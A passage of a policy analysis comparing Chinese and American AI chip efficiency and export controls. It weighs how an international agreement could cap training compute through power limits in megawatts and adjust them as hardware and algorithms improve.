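NVIDIA's sales of licensed chips to China then rose quickly, reaching $2.4 billion in its third quarter, but on November 17 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said it was no longer shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she didn't explain the halt or say whether it would be permanent. If an H200 costs about $31,000, roughly the price of an H100, $2.4 billion would buy some 77,000 of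 them, enough to fill a 130 MW site.

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in foreign data centers. The report is secondhand, but American regulators clearly consider renting a problem. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that, under a rule that took effect on November 19, exporters need a license to supply a data center if they know it gives companies headquartered in China access to more than 12 million TPP. The limit also applies to the combined total of linked sites.

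The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 757 H100s or 85 Rubins. With the usual overhead factor of 2.44, the H100s would draw 1.3 MW and the Rubins 0.4 to 0.5 MW, so the threshold already corresponds to less power with each generation.

### Huawei's and Cambricon's accelerators

Huawei's Ascend 910B, which Chinese companies have used since 2023, does about 320 trillion BF16 operations per second at a rated power of about 400 watts, which is close to the A100's efficiency. The 910C combines two similar pieces of silicon in one package and does about 780 trillion. Both chips use a 7-nanometer-class process, and neither has FP8 or FP4 circuits. They can multiply 8-bit integers at twice their BF16 speed, which helps with serving models, but large training runs on them mostly use BF16.

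The 950 series is Huawei's first chip series with hardware for FP8 and FP4. Huawei's roadmap announcements give speeds and dates but no manufacturing process. Huawei lists an eight-chip server at 3.40 petaFLOP/s in BF16, 6.43 in FP8 and 12.48 in MXFP4. It rates 1,024 of the chips in its larger Atlas 950 system at up to 1,000 petaFLOP/s in FP8, which is about a fifth more per chip than in the server.

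| Chip | BF16 (trillion FLOP/s) | FP8 | FP4 | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | about 320 | – | – | In use |
| Ascend 910C | about 780 | – | – | In use |
| Ascend 950DT | about 520 | 980 | 1,950 | Shipping |
| Ascend 960DT | not given | 2,000 | 4,000 | Due in early 2027 |

The 950DT's BF16 figure, which assumes the same ratio between formats as in the eight-chip server, is a third lower than the 910C's. A developer who replaced 910Cs with the same number of 950DTs and kept training in BF16 would lose speed. Moving to FP8 would instead give a gain of about 25 percent, and FP4 would raise the peak 2.5-fold. Huawei has evidently bet on short formats, as NVIDIA has.

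TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that customers have deployed more than 1,000 supernodes (Huawei's term for a large group of tightly linked chips) based on the 910C, and that the 950 version is in commercial use. Huawei planned to start renting out 950s through its cloud service in China on September 30 and worldwide on November 30, according to TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026).

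The 960DT will match the H100's FP8 speed about five years after the H100 came out. Huawei says the 970 and 980 will follow in 2028 and 2029, each doubling performance again (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). That would give the 980 about 8 petaFLOP/s in FP8, less than half of what Rubin delivers now. These figures don't show how much compute per megawatt will improve, since that also depends on the new chips' power draw.

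Supply may hold Huawei back more than design. 三立新聞網's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水：「它」規模縮水* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, notes that Huawei has cut its planned 960 supernode from 15,488 chips to 4,096. Experts blame shortages of manufacturing capacity and high-bandwidth memory, and Huawei's Eric Xu concedes the company can't meet demand even within China.

Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, is a smaller supplier. Its main accelerator, the Siyuan 590, also uses a 7-nanometer-class process, and press reports put its 16-bit speed near the A100's. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that the company hoped to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, including its newer Siyuan 690, although only about a fifth of its most advanced chips worked when they came off the production line. Reliable figures for the 590's rated power are scarce, and accounts of its FP8 support are too vague to rely on, so any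 estimate of its compute per megawatt would be a guess.

### CloudMatrix against NVIDIA's rack

In April 2025, SemiAnalysis compared CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of Huawei's 910C chips, with NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72. It put CloudMatrix at about 300 petaFLOP/s in BF16 and 559 kilowatts, and NVIDIA's rack at about 180 petaFLOP/s and 145 kilowatts. Huawei's system is 1.7 times as fast but draws 3.9 times as much power, so each operation takes 2.3 times as much energy.

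The speeds agree with the ratings of the individual chips: 384 × 0.78 is 300, and 72 × 2.5 is 180. The 910C's rating and the GB200 rack's power are less certain. Huawei's engineers have since given 0.752 petaFLOP/s for each 910C, which lowers the system's total to 289 petaFLOP/s. NVIDIA's tests started from 125 kilowatts per GB200 rack, not 145. With both changes, the ratio rises to 2.8.

Part of the gap comes from the network. A GB200 rack connects its 72 chips with short copper cables, while CloudMatrix connects chips across 16 cabinets with nearly 7,000 optical modules, which need power to turn electrical signals into light and back. According to 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026), Huawei's 960 supernode will use 5,500 optical units of a new type in place of 48,000 ordinary modules, saving more than 550 kilowatts. That is almost as much as an entire CloudMatrix draws, or about 134 watts for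 each of the supernode's 4,096 chips.

BF16 is the most favorable format for Huawei's older system because it is the fastest one the 910C has for training. CloudMatrix uses 4.6 times as much energy per operation as GB200s running FP8, and 9.3 times as much as GB200s running FP4.

These higher ratios overstate the gap in training, because FP4 on the GB200 has so far made training only 1.4 to 2 times as fast as BF16, not four times. Multiplying the BF16 ratio by that gain gives a gap of 3.2 to 4.6 times. The gap also depends on utilization. Huawei reported about 30 percent when it trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a 718-billion-parameter model, on some 6,000 Ascend chips in 2025. For clusters of 100,000 chips, 李 quotes a Huawei executive's figure of 35 percent, up from 20 percent, thanks to the new links between chips. 财经网 reports a 2.75-fold improvement from a Huawei simulation of a cluster that size.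 The two claims don't match, and results from a real training run would be better evidence than either.

### The 2026 systems

NVIDIA's current system is the Rubin rack, and Huawei's is the Atlas 950. Huawei lists 64 chips per cabinet and a 100-kilowatt power supply. The supply must be for one cabinet, since sharing 100 kilowatts among 1,024 chips would leave each with less than 100 watts. The cabinet may draw much less than this maximum, so dividing its computing speed by 100 kilowatts gives a low estimate of its efficiency. However, the calculation leaves out the separate communication cabinets, and including their power would lower the estimate.

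| System | Power (kW) | BF16 (trillion FLOP per joule) | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CloudMatrix 384 | 559 | 0.54 | – | – |
| Atlas 950, one cabinet | up to 100 | 0.33 or more | 0.63 or more | 1.25 or more |
| GB200 NVL72 | 145 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Rubin NVL72 | 227 | 1.3 | 5.6 | 11.1 |

In FP8 and FP4, Rubin does up to 8.9 times as many operations per joule as the Atlas 950. If the Huawei cabinet draws only half of its supply, the ratio is still about 4.4. In BF16, the ratio is up to 3.8.

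Huawei's strategy is to use more chips. Tom's Hardware describes it as a "brute force approach" for a company that admits it can't match NVIDIA's processors. The original plan for the Atlas 950 called for 8,192 chips, which Techzine says would fill 128 computing cabinets and 32 communication cabinets and take up about 1,000 square meters. Peddie's *Huawei 950 SuperCluster isn't so super* compares those 160 cabinets with five Rubin racks of about the same FP4 speed. It uses NVIDIA's headline figure, which depends on skipping zeros. At the dense rate, matching the Atlas 950 would take six or seven Rubin racks, which would still fit in a small room.

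### What equal megawatts would give each side

Suppose an agreement allows each side a 100 MW site. The table shows the site's peak compute with different chips. The rows for whole systems include the usual allowances for networking between racks and for cooling, while the rows for single chips use the full overhead of 2.44.

| Equipment | BF16 (exaFLOP/s) | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 15 | 30 | – |
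| CloudMatrix 384 | 34 | – | – |
| Atlas 950 | 21 or more | 39 or more | 78 or more |
| H200 | 58 | 116 | – |
| GB200 NVL72 | 78 | 156 | 311 |
| Rubin NVL72 | 80 | 348 | 696 |

A 100 MW site full of Rubins training in FP8 has about ten times the peak compute of a CloudMatrix site of the same power. The CloudMatrix site would need a little over 1,000 MW to match it, and 231 MW to match a 100 MW site of GB200s training in BF16.

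The table also shows why a power reading is harder to interpret in China than in the United States. A Chinese site might contain H20s, Ascends, licensed H200s or smuggled Blackwells, and an inspector would have to look inside to know which. The best of these chips could deliver 20 times as much training compute as the worst on the same power.

Inefficient chips make a site easier to find. A 10^26 run that needs 86 MW on CloudMatrix would be well above the roughly 10 MW at which satellite images seem to become reliable for detection, and the same run spread over a year would still need about 24 MW. On Rubins, the year-long run could fit in 4 to 5 MW at measured speeds. Searching for large power loads would therefore expose a secret Chinese run on Chinese chips more readily than a secret American one, and Chinese negotiators would presumably notice this.

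### Sudden changes in access to chips

An agreement could give the side with worse chips more power, but this would balance the two sides only until one of them changed its chips. For example, 100 MW of GB200s in the United States and 231 MW of CloudMatrix systems in China would have equal peak performance in BF16. If China filled the same 231 MW with H200s, its peak would be 1.7 times the American one, whether both sides used BF16 or both used FP8. With GB200s, it would be 2.3 times the American peak.

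Access to chips can change within months. If all 879,000 chips that the US government had approved by May were H200s, their combined peak BF16 throughput would be about 2.9 times that of a thousand CloudMatrix systems. Smuggling, a better SMIC process or a change in US policy could have similar effects.

The United States could also gain suddenly by replacing the 100 MW of GB200s with Rubins, which would multiply the site's FP8 peak by 2.2 while China's stayed the same. But NVIDIA depends on factories in Taiwan, and a blockade or war there would stop most American upgrades while SMIC kept producing.

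Renting compute abroad is another way to get around a national limit. If a Chinese developer trains a model in Malaysia on American chips, the power appears on a Malaysian meter. An agreement would have to specify whether the compute counts toward the limit of the country where the chips are or the country whose company uses them.

### How each side might argue

The choice of unit largely determines who gets more compute. The table gives the American side's peak, using Rubins in FP8, as a multiple of China's when both have the same allowance. The TPP row uses each chip's highest TPP.

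| Equal limit on | China uses CloudMatrix in BF16 | China uses the Atlas 950 in FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 22 | 18 |
| Megawatts | 10 | up to 9 |
| TPP | 2 | about 1 |
| FLOP/s | 1 | 1 |

An American negotiator could defend equal megawatts as simple and neutral. Both sides would face the same limit, measured the same way, and neither would have to reveal its chips or stop improving them. China would likely reply that its chips are inefficient partly because the United States has blocked it from getting better ones, so an equal power cap would make the effect of American export controls part of a treaty. China could ask instead for equal FLOP/s, a larger power allowance, or the right to buy better chips under the deal.

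The United States might find it awkward to reject a limit based on performance, since its own export rules use TPP for both single chips and rented data centers. Its strongest objection would be the practical one that a limit in FLOP/s requires inspectors to know which chips are in every building, including classified ones. China might be just as reluctant to allow that.

Over a longer period, the two sides' preferences could reverse. A Chinese site that moved from CloudMatrix in BF16 to chips as efficient as Rubin in FP4 would multiply its training compute by 21 without drawing more power, while an American site already using Rubin would have to wait for new designs. A Chinese government that expected to catch up might accept equal megawatts and treat the difference as temporary. The United States would then have more reason to keep its export controls, because every efficient chip it sold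 would raise China's compute under the cap. Equal power caps could leave both countries arguing about chip sales for as long as the agreement lasted.

Equal FLOP/s seems the fairer basis if the purpose is to keep either side from getting ahead in training.

### Cheap power helps in a race but not under a cap

Without a limit, inefficient chips are a fairly small handicap for a country with plenty of electricity. For each exaFLOP/s of BF16, CloudMatrix draws about 1.06 MW more than GB200 racks. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $560,000 a year before cooling, which is less than 3 percent of the roughly $22 million that GB200 racks with the same compute would cost.

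China can also build the power supply. It added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024, about a third of total US capacity, although much of it was solar and wind, which run only part of the time. A Chinese developer short of efficient chips can install more inefficient ones, and Huawei's chip output will probably limit it before the grid does.

A power cap removes this option, and the country that could most easily have afforded the extra power loses the most. Once a site reaches 100 MW, cheaper electricity lowers its bill but doesn't let it run more chips, so the 2.3-fold difference in energy per operation becomes a 2.3-fold difference in compute.

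The level of the cap also affects which country it restricts. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China had about two million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which would draw about 3.4 gigawatts if they were all H100s and more if many were Ascends. A national cap of 10 gigawatts might not restrict China for years, because it would not have enough chips to use that much power. The United States has most of the world's AI chips and would have to turn many of them off under the same cap, so it would be the country calling equal megawatts unfair.

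## Adjusting limits as hardware improves

A 100 MW limit that suits both sides today would allow about 20 times as much peak compute in ten years, so a lasting agreement needs a way to lower it. The closest precedent is American export controls on computers, where new hardware kept exceeding the performance threshold in the regulations. The US government raised the threshold seven times between 1994 and 2002, and later had to change what the threshold measured.

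### An export limit that doubled every year

Early export controls measured computer speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Exporters needed a license to sell computers above a set MTOPS limit to countries such as China and Russia. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) describes most of the changes to that limit.

| Date | Limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Limit for military buyers (MTOPS) |
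|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The first two rows give the speed at which any computer counted as high-performance, because the rules did not yet sort countries into tiers. The limit rose 970-fold over the ten years, close to doubling every year, but the rise was very uneven. The civilian limit did not change for three and a half years after January 1996, then rose 27-fold in the next two and a half years.

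The 1994 change reflected new technology and new uses for it. The 1996 limits followed a study for the Commerce and Defense Departments, in which Stanford researchers advised basing limits on important military uses and on what governments could still control. In practice, the second came to dominate. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report, says officials should set the limit just above what buyers of concern can get from suppliers outside the United States. Officials also had to allow for the clusters those buyers could build from cheap computers.

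The last increase relied on a bad forecast, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), an audit for Congress. Manufacturers had told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, which would come close to 190,000 MTOPS, would sell in large numbers in early 2002. Officials did not check this independently. GAO's auditors contacted the ten companies that the President's report named as makers of such servers and found only one producing them. Computers at or below the new limit could meet 98 percent of the Defense Department's military computing needs. Defense officials told the auditors that they had based the limit on the market and on what they could control, not on military uses.

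The United States also acted without its partners in the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum of 33 countries that coordinates export controls. The partners' limit stayed at 28,000.

Congress had tried to slow the increases by making the President justify each one and wait before parts of it took effect, for six months at first and for 60 days from October 2000. Exporters had to notify the government before selling computers above a certain speed. Because of the wait, a new notification level of 28,000 MTOPS took effect on February 28, 2001, only 20 days before a level of 85,000 MTOPS replaced it.

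Manufacturers pushed for these changes because an outdated limit blocked sales of ordinary products. An outdated power limit would instead be too loose, because the same megawatts allow more compute as chips improve. The companies under the limit would have no reason to complain, so if the number stays in place until somebody acts, it will probably stay too high.

### How a 64-bit measure missed AI chips

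MTOPS counted operations on short numbers as well as long ones. By the early 2000s cheap processors had extra circuits for short numbers, mainly to handle sound and video. These circuits inflated a computer's rating by up to a factor of two without making it better at simulating weapons. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) therefore replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), which leaves short numbers out:

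**APP = weight × peak 64-bit operations per second, in trillions**

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors, a type found in specialized supercomputers, and 0.3 for others. A computer's APP is the sum of its processors' weighted speeds. The new limit was 0.75, which a computer without vector processors reached at 2.5 trillion 64-bit operations a second. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's case for this limit also fell short of what the law required.

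Counting only 64-bit arithmetic made sense for nuclear weapons design, but AI training hardly uses it. NVIDIA's GB200 does about 40 trillion 64-bit operations a second, which gives it an APP of 12 at the lower weight. The newer GB300 does about 1.4 trillion, for an APP of 0.42. The GB300 is 50 percent faster than the GB200 in FP4, but its APP is 29 times lower. A computer with a single GB300 would have been under the 2006 limit.

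### What the 2022 and 2023 rules count

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) counted operations on short numbers again. For chips with links of at least 600 gigabytes a second, it set a limit of 4,800 on speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by bit length. This measure became TPP. NVIDIA's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a score of 4,992, just over the limit.

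Three details of the 2022 rule would be useful in any hardware index. Exporters had to use dense speeds. If a chip handled several number formats, they had to use the one with the highest product of speed and bit length. They also had to use the highest speed the maker claimed in a manual or brochure.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the link test, which NVIDIA's H800 had passed. Companies had also complained that they could calculate the 2022 figure in several ways, so the Bureau defined it more strictly and gave it its current name. It added a second measure:

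**performance density = TPP ÷ area of the chip's silicon in square millimeters**

The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that these changes were meant to stop buyers from combining many small chips to replace one restricted chip. The 2023 rule covers data center chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, or with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,840 and an area of 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 19.5. If NVIDIA cut the design into quarters, each piece would have a TPP of about 3,960 but the same density, so it would still need a license. NVIDIA would have to cut the design into ten pieces to get each one below 1,600.

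A lower band covers chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20, with a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, falls just outside both ranges, which shows how a designer who knows the exact limits can build a chip just below them.

None of these measures includes electricity, so a power limit needs an index of its own.

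### Five designs for a power limit

The simplest design is a fixed limit in megawatts, which requires only a meter. A second design lowers the limit on a schedule. Lowering it by 25 percent a year cancels out a 33 percent yearly gain in efficiency, which is about the long-run rate for AI chips.

A third design calculates the limit from the best hardware:

**limit = permitted compute ÷ (time × best available compute per megawatt × utilization)**

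For example, Rubin racks have an FP8 peak of about 3.5×10^18 operations per second per megawatt. At 40 percent utilization, 100 MW of them would do 1.2×10^27 operations in 100 days. If the agreement permits that many operations, the formula gives a limit of 100 MW. If a new chip doubles compute per megawatt, the limit falls to 50 MW.

The assumed length of the training run matters as much as the chip. Holding a year-long run to 1.2×10^27 operations would require a limit of 27 MW. Assuming 100 percent utilization would give a firm upper bound on training compute but would lower the limit for a 100-day run to 40 MW.

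A fourth design is a table that gives each type of chip its own limit. The owner declares which chips the site contains and looks up how many megawatts are allowed.

The last design has a technical body review the limit periodically. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, has a technical body to coordinate restrictions and verification, and an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, to govern the agreement. The treaty requires few parties to agree to a change so that it can adapt quickly. It sets limits in operations and chips, but the same arrangement would work for megawatts.

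The next table runs a 100 MW limit through ten years under each design. It assumes that:

- the site starts with Rubins training in FP8, and its owner always installs the newest chips
- chip efficiency follows the central projection, rising 33 percent in the first year and 20 percent in the tenth, or 9.8-fold in total
- training in FP4 becomes practical at the end of year four and doubles the site's speed
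- the scheduled cut, the formula and the table of chips all update at the end of each year, while the technical body resets the limit every three years

Compute is relative to what the agreement originally permitted.

| Design | Limit after ten years (MW) | Highest compute along the way | Compute after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Cut of 25 percent a year | 5.6 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
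| Formula, counting FP4 once it works | 5.1 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Formula, counting FP4 from the start | 5.1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Table by declared chip | 5.1 for the newest chips, 50 for the first Rubins | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Review every three years | 6.1 | 4.0 | 1.2 |

The scheduled cut works well here partly by luck, because the move to FP4 makes up for chips improving more slowly than the schedule assumes. In the low projection, chip efficiency rises only 4.5-fold and FP4 training never becomes practical, so the same schedule would leave the site with a quarter of its original compute. In the high projection, better chips and shorter formats together give a 115-fold gain, and the schedule would leave the site with 6.5 times its original compute. The formula adjusts for the actual gain in all three cases, provided that somebody measures the chips properly.

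### When a new format arrives between reviews

The error in the power limit is the gain from better chips since the last update multiplied by the gain from the new number format. The technical body sets a limit of 44 MW at the end of year three. By the end of year six, when the next review begins, chips are twice as efficient and FP4 has doubled training speed again, so the site has four times the permitted compute.

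More frequent reviews would not help if the reviewers measured the wrong format. If they had set a limit for H100s in BF16 in 2022 and measured Rubins in BF16 in 2026, they would have found 1.2 to 1.6 times as much compute per megawatt and cut the limit by a fifth to a third. An owner using Rubin's FP4 circuits could then have had 8.75 times the permitted peak, though the gain in completed training would have been smaller. Applying APP to the GB300 would have led to the same kind of mistake.

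Changing formats partway through an agreement also means converting the old limit. In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security had to convert several minor limits that had no agreed value in the new unit. Its staff looked for a chip that matched each old limit, calculated that chip's APP, and rounded up. For a limit of 6 MTOPS, they used the 1980s Intel 386 and got an APP of 0.00001. This method works less well for AI formats because the result depends on which chip is used. A limit of 10^20 operations per second in BF16 becomes 2×10^20 in FP8 if the reference chip is an H100, and 4.4×10^20 if it is a Rubin.

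Negotiators could avoid most of the problem by rating each chip in the fastest format its circuits support, whether or not anyone trains in it yet. Owners would then have less compute than intended in the early years. In the example, their limit would start at 50 MW, which would give them half the intended compute or a little more until FP4 training worked. New circuits usually appear before developers learn to train with them, so reviewers would have some warning of the next format.

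### Who measures the chips

A fixed limit or a scheduled cut requires no measurement. The other designs need a figure for operations per joule, and the obvious source is the chip's maker.

Under export controls, a chip maker gains from a low official speed, but it also wants customers to know how fast the chip is. Using the highest speed claimed in its brochures therefore helps prevent understatement. This would work less well for a power limit, because customers would also prefer a low official speed, as long as the chip was efficient in use. A maker could, for example, sell a chip with some of its speed locked and unlock it later through software.

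Whoever sets the limit could also choose the power rating carefully. If the limit for a Rubin site were based on the chip's efficiency at 2,300 watts but the owner ran the chip at 1,800, the site could be allowed up to 28 percent more megawatts than intended.

Independent laboratories could catch most of this by testing chips at several power settings. The United States already requires outside tests for some chips that companies want to sell to China. The technical body should have its own test equipment, because officials did badly in 2002 when they relied on manufacturers' sales forecasts.

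The formula is harder to manipulate because it uses only the best available chip, so one maker can't raise the limit much by understating its chip's performance if a rival's is nearly as good. But the parties would have to agree on what "available" means. If it means any chip in existence, an announcement by NVIDIA would lower the limit for Chinese sites that can't buy the chip. If it means chips on sale to everyone, American sites could use better chips than the formula assumes.

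### Existing sites and weaker chips

Setting power limits by declared chip works best for sites with unequal hardware. This table gives the power at which each type of equipment reaches a peak of 348 exaFLOP/s, the FP8 peak of 100 MW of Rubin racks.

| Equipment | Limit without counting FP4 (MW) | Limit counting FP4 (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | 1,020 | 1,020 |
| NVIDIA H200 | 300 | 300 |
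| NVIDIA GB200 NVL72 | 223 | 112 |
| NVIDIA Rubin NVL72 | 100 | 50 |

A Chinese site with Huawei's older chips would be allowed ten times as much power as an American site with Rubins, which would give both sites the same peak compute. None of the other designs adjusts the power limit for the type of chip.

The table also gives owners a strong incentive to lie about which chips they use. An owner who declared CloudMatrix systems but installed Rubins would have ten times the permitted compute, and the meter reading would still look normal. Inspectors would have to go inside and identify the chips. Once they can do that, they can also apply a limit in FLOP/s directly and use the megawatt reading as a cross-check.

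A single falling limit is hard on owners who don't upgrade. Under the 25 percent schedule, a site that kept its first Rubins would have to switch off a quarter of its equipment after one year and more than two-thirds after four, even though its chips had not improved. Many owners would buy new chips instead.

The agreement could exempt old sites as long as they kept their old chips. That would again require inspections, and owners could still switch to a shorter number format in software. An exempt site should therefore have its power limit halved when FP4 training becomes practical, which is why the first Rubins end up at 50 MW in the ten-year comparison.

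If inspectors have only a power meter at the site boundary, a scheduled cut in the limit with a review every year or two seems the best of these options. Its main advantage is that the cuts continue when the parties can't agree, whereas a fixed limit would let compute grow as chips improve. Whoever wants a higher limit has to bring evidence that chips have improved more slowly than expected. A schedule that cuts too quickly or too slowly could still do a lot of damage before the first review.

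### Algorithmic progress

Even a perfect hardware index would not stop AI from becoming more capable, because researchers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations. MIRI estimates this progress at about threefold a year, which compounds to a factor of 59,000 over ten years, compared with 20 for hardware in the central projection.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so even a well-enforced limit at that level would have allowed them.

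An index that cancelled out this progress would soon make the limit absurdly low. After ten years, the hardware formula lowers the limit from 100 MW to 5.1 MW. Dividing that by 59,000 gives 86 watts, about the power of a bright incandescent bulb.

The best reply is that a hardware index is meant only to hold compute constant. This is still worth doing because gains in hardware and algorithms multiply. Under a fixed power limit, together they would raise a site's effective compute more than a millionfold in ten years, and the index would reduce that increase by a factor of 20. Algorithms might also improve more slowly under a limit, because researchers find and test new methods by training models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

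The reply is weaker for an agreement meant to last for decades. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that if the compute needed for a dangerous model keeps shrinking, searches for hidden chips will fail first. Monitoring at known facilities would work for longer but cost more, because more people could break the rules.

Scher and colleagues' draft bans research that advances frontier AI, and countries would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that medium-sized training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would be evidence of banned research. These checks would burden the parties far more than a meter does, and it is much less certain that they would work.

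Under the formula for a power limit, the parties can respond to better algorithms by lowering permitted compute, which reflects a judgment about which models are too dangerous to build. After a breakthrough in training methods, they could cut permitted compute by a factor of ten without changing how they measure chips' compute per megawatt.
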